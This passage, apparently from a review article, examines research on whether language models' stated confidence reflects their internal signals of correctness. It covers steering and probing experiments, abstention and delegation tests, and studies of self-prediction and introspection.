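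For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues copied the conversation and replaced only the answer with the correct one. They measured the model's leaning towards high confidence as its average raw score for six high figures, from 70 to 99, minus its average for six low ones, from 0 to 30. They kept only the cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered this measure. The model's confidence in these cases is unusually misplaced, since it is higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one.

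The next step was to estimate how much each component contributed to the difference. The components were attention heads, which carry information between positions, and the blocks in each layer that process one position at a time. For each connection between components, the estimate was roughly:

contribution ≈ (output with wrong answer − output with correct answer) × sensitivity of the confidence measure to that output

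Adding up each component's connections gave it a score. The highest-scoring components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and eight of Qwen's top ten for one question set were also in its top ten for the other two. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the confidence measure in the selected cases.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the outputs of the ten top-scoring components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. In one version, they replaced each component's output with its average output in the correct-answer conversations. In the other, they steered each component's output by subtracting part of the average difference between its outputs in the wrong-answer and correct-answer conversations. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence.

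| Questions | Model | Unchanged | Outputs replaced | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people and things | Qwen | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Facts about people and things | Llama | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Google searches | Qwen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Google searches | Llama | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Academic multiple choice | Qwen | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Academic multiple choice | Llama | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

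This is good evidence that the components influence the figure, but much weaker evidence that the models became better at recognizing their mistakes, because lowering every figure would also reduce ECE in an overconfident model. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC after the changes, but do report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Poor separation of right from wrong answers raises this score, as does poor calibration. For Llama on the factual questions, replacing the outputs gave the lowest ECE (0.018) but a Brier score of 0.161. A moderate amount of steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The replacement had probably erased some useful differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.

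Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy, gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. For Qwen on the Google searches, its ECE was 0.016. They present their interventions as evidence about the mechanism and don't claim to beat such methods.

### Confident in what it said

In the selected cases, confidence might have fallen because the model detected that the correct answer was different in some important way. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen with other replacements. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

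| Replacement | Example | Average change in confidence measure | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true." Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd, and mostly the same components caused the drop.

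The conclusion is fair for these cases, but they were all wrong answers that the model strongly preferred to the truth, so almost any replacement was likely to lower its confidence. Cases in which the correct answer raised confidence were excluded. When the same search was run on those, none of the top ten components matched. The model therefore seems to have other components that can respond in the right direction, which the control experiment doesn't describe.

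The model probably favoured the answer it would have written, as in Kim and Kang's swaps. "What it said" can't mean that the model remembered writing the answer, because the replacement was also in the assistant's turn.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the confidence components with those that recall the factual answer. Their reported overlap works out to about three of the top ten, which they see as a sign that stated confidence is poorly connected to factual knowledge. I find this less persuasive than the substitutions, because writing a number and recalling a name are different tasks and would need some different components even in a model that reported its uncertainty perfectly.

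### A forecaster that ranks its answers well

A model can lose information when it states its confidence and still preserve the ranking of its answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. It reasons in writing, gives an answer and then states a probability. The researchers work at Eternis, which makes the forecaster, and at Goodfire, which studies models' internals. Their probe combined the model's internal states from across its written reasoning.

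On 3,020 replies, the probe and the stated probability separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but overconfident above it. Forecasts the model rated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it rated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

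The model's stated probabilities ranked its forecasts about as well as the probe did, but they were miscalibrated. Anyone with a record of its past forecasts could correct much of this without looking inside the model, by reading 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44. This correction would not change the order of the forecasts or the AUROC. The stated probabilities already contain most of what the probe found about which forecasts are likely to fail, so it would be wrong to describe the model as hiding that knowledge.

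This isn't true of every model, or even of this one on all questions. On a set of questions from Al Jazeera, the AUROC of its stated probabilities fell to 0.587. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
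| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The stated figures are worse here in both respects. Some of the probe's advantage may come from reasoning traces that already contain the answer or a probability. With those replies excluded, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the uncertainty interval for the second difference included zero. The stated figures from Eternis's own model ranked forecasts better, possibly because Eternis had trained it for forecasting, but the study doesn't test this.

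### A stored signal can be a poor guide

Miao and Ungar call poor stated confidence a "readout failure", and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the term to the pattern across several of these results. This seems to conflict with the evidence for cached retrieval, in which Gemma's stated confidence came from a stored state.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can correctly read a stored signal that is a poor guide to correctness. Suppose Gemma stores an assessment of how well an answer fits the question, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.8. If it then states 80% for each, it has read the assessment correctly, but the figure doesn't separate the right answer from the wrong one because the assessment didn't either. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, Gemma's mean token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC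 of 0.75, and its stated confidence did slightly worse, so the signal behind the stated figure was useful but far from perfect.

The model's state at the line break can also contain better information about correctness that doesn't affect the stated figure. That state consists of thousands of numbers, and the direction that determines stated confidence is only one of many. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found two roughly orthogonal directions, one for whether an answer was correct and one for whether the model would later stand by it.

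The studies also measure different kinds of confidence. Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt asked the model to rate whether it could solve a problem, without showing it an answer. Their accuracy probe predicted how often the model would succeed, which is close to measuring how hard the question is for that model. Gemma rated a particular answer, and most of the information that predicted its stated confidence appeared only after that answer was in the text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its probes had lower calibration errors when they read states from after a solution than from before it. Evidence that a model's stated confidence leaves out a signal about the question therefore doesn't show that it leaves out the model's assessment of a finished answer.

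Assessing only the finished answer would miss some errors that can be detected elsewhere in the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model was calculating from corrupted input. The probes found corruption that the model's stated confidence did not reflect, and that confidence behaved like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. If a calculation goes wrong early but ends in a reasonable-looking number, the number alone gives little sign of the error.

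## Stated confidence as a predictor of what the model does next

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with what it does next, such as keeping or withdrawing its answer. Psychologists developed behavioural measures of confidence for animals, which can't report how sure they are. In a rodent experiment that Kumaran uses as a template, the animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. The reward comes after a variable delay, and the animal can wait for it or leave and start a new trial. Researchers infer its confidence from its willingness to wait. In other experiments, animals can opt out of trials they find too hard.

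Language models can report their confidence, but Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues for testing them the way researchers test animals, by their decisions. A convincing self-report may only repeat human writing from the model's training text, and a decision that depends on being right is harder to copy.

### Answering first and deciding later

In a June 2026 preprint, Kumaran adapted the rodent design to language models. The model first answers a question. In a separate request, it receives the question and its answer and rates its confidence, on the ten-phrase scale or from 0 to 100. In a third request, it receives the question and answer again, without the rating, and chooses either to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which amounts to saying "I don't know". The first two requests don't mention this choice.

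The study covers eight models, four that answered directly and four that reasoned in writing first, counting Qwen 3 235B once in each group. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions, here with four options), MMLU-Pro (science and engineering questions with ten options), the hard part of SuperGPQA (expert questions, mostly with ten options) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions with open answers). The models that answered directly were tested only on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro.

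Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, but also 65% of its right ones.

Kumaran compared stated confidence with a calibrated token probability. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen option after dividing the log-probability ℓ of every option by a constant T:

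calibrated probability = e^(ℓ(chosen) / T) ÷ Σ e^(ℓ(option) / T)

T is chosen using a separate set of questions, so that the calibrated probabilities match accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, T was 4.1. If the model gave one option a raw probability of 98% and split the rest evenly among the other three, that option's calibrated probability would be about 53%.

Each measure gets two AUROCs for the same answers: the usual one for correctness, and one for abstaining, which is the chance that an answer the model kept has a higher rating than one it withheld. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

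gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

These are the results on SimpleQA for the models that answered directly, with confidence on the ten-phrase scale:

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstaining | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
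| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones here, but it separates kept answers from withheld ones much better. Its gap averages +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, rating scale and decision prompt, while the average for token probability over 23 combinations is indistinguishable from zero. The contrast is less clear for individual models, since token probability also has gaps of about +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The 46 combinations are also not independent, because 30 of them come from the four models that answered directly, and the same answers are counted again for each scale and prompt.

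### Removing the part that token probability explains

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence estimates something other than correctness. Suppose a model tries to estimate whether each answer is right, does it badly, and withholds every answer it rates below 70%. Its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness badly. Kumaran acknowledges this and, in a further analysis, looks for a part of stated confidence that is unrelated to correctness.

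The analysis treats calibrated token probability as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. It fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracts the predicted confidence from the stated confidence for each answer. If the line predicts 70% and the model stated 85%, the remainder is +15 points. A negative remainder means the model stated less confidence than the line predicts. The analysis then recomputes both AUROCs using only the remainders.

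For the models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). How well it predicted abstention varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the AUROC for Gemma 4 was 0.77, nearly as high as with the original ratings, but for GPT-4o on the same questions it was only 0.54.

Kumaran also reversed the procedure, removing from token probability whatever stated confidence could explain. The remainder predicted both correctness (median 0.69) and abstention (0.63). Each measure therefore improves on the other's prediction of whether the model abstains, but only token probability adds much to predicting whether its answer is correct.

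In several cases, the remainder of stated confidence had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, meaning that unexpectedly high ratings went with wrong answers. Kumaran treats this reversal as evidence that the remainder is not extra information about correctness. But the method can produce a reversal by itself. If a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, subtracting the line leaves little except token probability with its sign reversed. This happened with Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of which were 100. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.80 for correctness there, and the remainder had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing token probability would give. Ratings on the ten-phrase scale also contain many ties, which would push the result in the same direction.

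Ties also lower the AUROC for abstention, so they can't explain why the remainder predicts the decision. A regression on all the measures together also supports the main pattern, without relying on remainders. Token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the regression could explain about correctness, while the stated ratings typically added about 2%.

### An opinion about the answer or a readiness to keep it

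Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. The paper tests an alternative account, in which stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold. The paper argues that, on this account, the part of stated confidence that doesn't track correctness is noise and shouldn't predict anything.

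This doesn't follow if the noise is part of the estimate that the model compares with its threshold. Suppose the evidence for an answer supports a confidence of 0.65, the model overestimates it by 0.10, and the threshold is 0.70. The model's estimate is then 0.75, and it keeps the answer only because of the error. Across many questions, such errors would predict which answers the model keeps but not which are correct. A separate readiness to commit would produce the same pattern. The analysis is evidence against noise that enters only when the model writes the confidence figure, because that noise couldn't affect a decision made in another request.

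A shared error is plausible because the model judges the same displayed text when it rates an answer and when it decides whether to keep it. Both prompts open with the same sentence and repeat the question, the options and the answer. A wrong answer that looks convincing during the rating will probably look convincing again during the decision. The ratings could therefore be sincere estimates of correctness, even if they contain the same mistake as the decisions.

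The effect of the decision prompt's wording is another reason to doubt a fixed disposition. The standard prompt warns the model that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. Its stated confidence was the same in both cases because it came from an earlier request. A rating can't reflect how ready a model is to commit if a sentence the model hasn't seen yet can change that readiness so much. It could reflect an assessment of the answer, which the model later compares with a stricter or looser standard. The gap for stated confidence remained under the neutral prompt, with a median of +0.16 on the ten-phrase scale, as expected under this explanation too.

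The reasoning models had a similar gap for stated confidence, positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But their token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence, because a model that has finished reasoning usually gives its chosen answer a probability near 1, however uncertain it was earlier. Kumaran therefore cut most of the traces off at 95% of their length and asked the model for its current answer. Even so, token probability predicted correctness less well than stated confidence in four of the seven combinations that had both. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, token probability had an AUROC of 0.54 and stated confidence had 0.70. Subtracting such a poor measure leaves much of the evidence in the remainder, so the remainder's success at predicting abstention does not indicate a separate commitment signal.

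### A decision that can be read before the request

Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's internal state at the post-answer position, where earlier interventions on Gemma 3 had changed stated confidence. The text up to that point contained the question, the options and the answer, but no request to commit or abstain. A probe predicting whether the model would later commit or abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, and a probe predicting whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66.

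The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about what the state is for. The decision is the model's own response to almost the same text, so the state should already contain most of what determines it. Whether the answer is correct depends on facts that the model may not have. Gemma 4's calibrated token probability also had an AUROC of 0.66 for correctness on these questions, so the correctness probe may have reached the limit of the information the model has. A more informative result is that the decision probe scored about 0.12 higher than a prediction from all three confidence measures combined. The state evidently contains information about the coming decision that neither the ratings nor the token probabilities express.

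Kumaran argues that this signal forms largely after the model has settled on an answer, because probes at the end of the question did much worse, at 0.68 for the decision. But that position comes before the list of options, so the comparison does not show how much of the signal forms while the model reads the options and how much depends on the answer that follows them.

The steering experiment started from two directions in Gemma 4's internal states, one separating answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other separating answers with high and low token probability. Kumaran subtracted from the first direction the part that it shared with the second:

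confidence-only direction = v − (v · u) u

Here v is the direction for stated confidence and u is the direction for token probability, scaled to length 1. Pushing the state at the end of the decision prompt towards low confidence along the remaining direction made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions before any push. Pushing along the corresponding direction for token probability also changed the abstention rate.

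This is causal evidence that something associated with stated confidence can influence the decision. It doesn't show that a disposition to commit is responsible, since lowering a model's estimate that its answer is right should also make it abstain. Kumaran claims only that the stated rating and the decision draw on a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

### Abstaining without being shown an earlier answer

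An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of the problem of shared text. The researchers had models answer four-option SimpleQA questions, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, without showing the earlier answer. Confidence stated after the first answer predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and question difficulty. Rereading a displayed answer therefore can't fully explain the result, although the question and its four original options were the same both times.

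GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it declined to answer 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. It abstained about half the time when its calibrated token probability was 77%, and a rise of ten percentage points in that probability lowered its chance of abstaining by about twelve percentage points. Token probability predicted abstention far better than question difficulty, topic or how easily a search could find relevant knowledge.

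In the study, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Between the two extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. By these figures, the additional answers it gave under high-confidence steering were right about 51% of the time, so they were only somewhat less accurate than the answers it gave under low-confidence steering.

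The direction behind these results may represent a preference for or against abstaining as much as confidence, because Kumaran, Daw and colleagues built it from cases where the best real option was far ahead of the abstention option and cases where the two were close. The same problem affects their analysis of how steering works. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, but they measure that shift with the probabilities that decide which option the model picks, so the measure is close to a restatement of the choice.

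They also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o became more cautious as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction literally. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly:

threshold = 1.80 × token probability − 97.6

When GPT-4o's calibrated token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The original wording had little effect on Gemma 3, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably. Whether a model acts on its confidence evidently depends on how the request describes the task.

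Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also recorded Gemma 3's internal state at the colon just before its answer. This state explained 39% of the variance in the model's later stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. States at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of either. In multiple-choice tests, a good part of the information behind stated confidence is therefore available before the model answers, once it has read the options. The strong decision signal that the June study found after the answer thus seems less likely to result from the model having committed to an answer.

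### Delegating without any confidence report

Ackerman's experiments do not use confidence reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes the teammate's record on earlier questions. A model with a usable sense of its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

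Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on factual and scientific questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He first had each model answer every question to find out which ones were hard for it. He then measured how strongly its earlier success on a question predicted its decision to answer, controlling for visible cues such as topic and question length. The two were correlated in many models, especially newer ones, but never above 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when he replaced earlier success with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options.

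The visible cues often predicted the decision to delegate at least as well as stated confidence did. Some models used these cues in the wrong direction. For instance, some were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the models did better. A habit of speech seems to carry over into action here, with the model delegating the kind of question that a person would be expected to find difficult.

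Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Reluctance to delegate explains some of the failures. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always favoured answering. A model's confidence can therefore be weakly linked to its actions because it strongly prefers one action, not only because it lacks information about which answers are doubtful.

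The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that it had answered a question incorrectly and had it answer again without seeing its first answer. To avoid repeating that answer, the model needs some idea of what it was. In a neutral version, the model was told instead that its earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what was possible. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out random guessing, picking implausible options and added randomness as explanations on both multiple-choice sets. Different models succeeded in this game than in the Delegate Game, so knowing which answer one would give and knowing whether it is likely to be right may be separate abilities.

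### When the statement itself changes the decision

In these experiments, the text contained no confidence statement when the model made its decision. In an ordinary conversation, a stated figure stays in the text and can influence what follows. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, September 2026) measured this influence by adding a sentence to a model's reasoning. The researchers stopped the model just before the end of its reasoning trace on a problem, then added "I feel confident in my answer" to one copy of the trace and "I do not feel confident in my answer" to another. The model then continued reasoning from each copy and chose between answering and calling a tool for help.

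The experiment used nine open reasoning models and 1,000 problems from each of two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Adding a sentence that expressed doubt led to more tool calls than adding one that expressed confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Cutting the trace and continuing without a new sentence changed almost nothing, although a neutral sentence also had a large effect in one model.

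The added sentences did little better than chance at changing the right decisions. Saxena and Upadhyay called a change well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or switched to answering on one it had solved. A median of 42% of changes met this standard, only two points more than if the same number of changes had fallen at random. A figure below 50% isn't surprising, because most changes were towards the tool and the models could solve most problems without it. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B beat the random baseline by 18.8 points, while Gemma4-E4B changed its behaviour far more but did no better than chance.

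Without the added sentence, the models were slightly better at choosing when to ask for help. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they called the tool more often on problems they couldn't solve than on problems they could, by a median of 5.6 points. The added sentence changed their behaviour, but the change depended little on whether they could solve the problem. Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences themselves, so the result doesn't show how models respond to doubts that arise in their own reasoning. The researchers also never ran the tools to see whether help improved the answers.

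The experiment makes it harder to use later behaviour to check stated confidence. If a model states 40% and then asks for help in the same conversation, the figure and the request may both come from the same internal assessment. But the model may also be asking for help because "40%" is now in the text, and it might have done so even if a researcher had typed the figure.

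## Whether a model judges its own answers better than an outside observer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and states 40% confidence, and a second model, given the same question and answer, also estimates a 40% chance that the answer is correct. If the second model's estimates are as accurate as the first's across thousands of answers, that level of accuracy doesn't require access to the first model's internal states. The first model may still use those states to produce its estimates.

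Privileged access means information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. To test for it, researchers have the model and an observer predict whether the same answers are correct, then compare their scores. An observer that knows more facts than the model can score higher by spotting its errors. An observer can also score lower because it has never seen the model's work, so careful researchers train both on the same record of the model's past behaviour. An observer that also reads the model's reasoning trace is even harder for the model to outperform.

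### What would count as introspection

Researchers disagree about how much such a test can prove, partly because they define introspection differently. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not qualify, because many models would say the same. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could qualify if it is true and the training data contained no feedback to that effect. The definition does not specify how the model gets the information.

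*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) sets a harder test by requiring a model's answers about itself to match its own internal knowledge better than they match the knowledge of a nearly identical model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also describes a criterion from other work by Song, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

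Singh and colleagues use "introspection" only for a second process that takes a representation of the model's own computation as its input. Privileged access alone isn't enough. When a model labels a film review as positive, it reads the label from its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Their definition is stricter than Fleming and Daw's second-order confidence, which a model could satisfy by judging its answer as if someone else had written it.

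A weaker standard would require only that a report is accurate and that the thing it describes helped to cause it. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) studied models inferring their own temperature, a sampling setting. Temperature affects a model's internal states only through the text, so the model would have to guess the setting from how erratic its earlier writing looks. An accurate guess could meet the weaker standard, but another model could make the same guess from the same text.

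| Standard | A result that would count |
|---|---|
| Causal | Changing a stored confidence signal changes the stated figure |
| Binder and colleagues | A model predicts itself better than a rival trained on the same examples |
| Song and colleagues | A model predicts itself better than its similarity to other models would explain |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access, plus evidence of a separate process that monitors the first |

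The steering and swapping experiments on Gemma produced causal results. They didn't include an outside observer, so they can't show whether Gemma's confidence meets any of the other standards.

### A better-informed observer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts the correctness of its own answers better than another model does. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote full replies to academic multiple-choice questions, and a judge model marked the replies against the answer key. The researchers then trained each model to predict whether its own replies and the other model's were correct. The prediction was the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes".

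Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. An observer who knows the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without knowing how Llama arrived at it. The result shows that knowledge of the subject helped more than having produced the answer, but Llama may still have had some private information that Qwen's knowledge outweighed.

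To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues repeated the test without showing the replies, so the models had to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign that Llama has little privileged knowledge. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so an observer that always predicted success would have scored about the same. By this measure, neither model was much good at predicting which questions Llama would fail, so their similar scores are weak evidence that Llama has no private information about whether it will succeed.

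The rest of the study provides better evidence that predicting correctness is largely a general skill. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded replies from eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own replies. The broader training set had about eight times as many examples, but most of them came from other models, and they still helped. In another test, the predictor saw only the question, the chosen letter and the name of the model that had answered. Removing the name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model had answered helped it little.

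These predictors were each trained on roughly 10,000 graded answers per target model. They show what training can extract, which may differ from the confidence a chat model states when a user asks.

### How agreement between models hides a private signal

Two models can tie in such a test even if one of them has private information. For example, models A and B might answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only A is right on another 10, and only B is right on the last 10. An observer who can tell perfectly from B's internal states when B is right predicts that A will be right on exactly the same questions. These predictions are correct for 80 of the 100 questions. A's own states contain a private signal that also predicts A's results correctly 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly.

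| Questions | Number | Correct predictions about A from B's states | Correct predictions about A from A's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both right or both wrong | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Only one of them right | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The observer has no information specific to A, but the two models usually get the same questions right and wrong. This is why their scores are equal over all 100 questions and A seems to have no advantage.

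In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether its answers were correct. One probe used the model's own internal states, and the others used the states of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors.

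On the full question sets, probes trained on another model's states did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own states. Gemma was a partial exception, since its states predicted its own factual answers slightly better than any other model's states did. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictors of the other models' answers, so its advantage may come from representing the questions better.

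Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. A model's own states now gave an advantage on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but gave none in mathematics.

They describe the factual edge as about 5%, which is a share of the distance left to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUROC)

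Moving from an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.525 closes 5% of the gap to a perfect score. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger observer, Qwen3 32B, the three main models had a raw edge in AUROC of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, and the edge was no longer statistically significant in two of the nine combinations. These figures imply that a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions. The edge was larger in deeper layers, reaching 0.081 in the most favourable case, but even there the model's own states were a poor guide to whether its answer was correct.

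Restricting the test to disagreements also biases it against the observer. In the example, the observer scored 0 out of 20, where guessing would have scored 10, because every sign of B's success led to a wrong prediction on those questions. The same effect may partly explain the size of the real edge, but the edge's existence is harder to dismiss. If B's states mislead an observer in this way, they must contain a signal specific to B's own success, which is also private information. But the edge's practical value is doubtful, because an outsider usually can't tell in advance on which questions two models will differ.

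### Before there is an answer to judge

The probes, like Miao and Ungar's, read each model's state at the last token of the question, so they measured the model's chance of answering correctly, not its ability to judge a finished answer. The information might reflect whether the model has found something in memory about the person or place in the question. That would fit with the edge being close to zero in early layers and growing in later ones.

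Much of the probes' advantage over guessing came from the question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a bare list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of that advantage, depending on the question set. Topic is less specific to any one model, because training texts overlap and familiar topics are therefore easier for most models.

The timing also limits the result for mathematics. Factual answers were limited to 32 tokens and mathematical solutions to 2,048, and the model's state at the end of the question can't reflect a mistake it makes halfway through a solution. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty for any model. That may be right, but their experiment can't rule out a private signal that appears while the model is working. One of the two mathematics sets was also small, with 142 to 216 disputed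 problems for each pair of models.

### Predicting what one would say

In 2024, Binder and colleagues had found a much larger advantage in a task that favours the model more. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its reply to a prompt, or say whether its next number in a sequence would be even, without first writing the reply. They could check each prediction by running the prompt separately.

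Untrained models were poor at predicting their own behaviour, so Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of prompt it hadn't trained on. They also trained other models on the same examples of a target model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories, and the skill didn't carry over well to related tasks.

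A model could predict a property of its answer to a hypothetical prompt by running the prompt internally and reading off the property, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. This gives the model an obvious advantage over an outsider, but it only requires the model to start answering the question, not to monitor anything. We can also infer little about confidence from this advantage. A model that can predict it will write "Sydney" still has to determine whether Sydney is the capital, and an outsider may be better informed about that.

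Song and colleagues objected that a model might predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles a rival. They tested 21 open models, without extra training, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log p(model chooses sentence 1) − log p(model chooses sentence 2)

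The prompted measure came from asking models questions such as which sentence is better English. If a model uses its own knowledge to answer, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model. The models compared included versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

Models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance by both measures, but the two measures often disagreed within the same model. Across pairs of models, the measures matched more closely when the models were more alike, and a model's own two measures matched no more closely than this trend predicted. Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a second experiment on choosing which of two words better continues a text.

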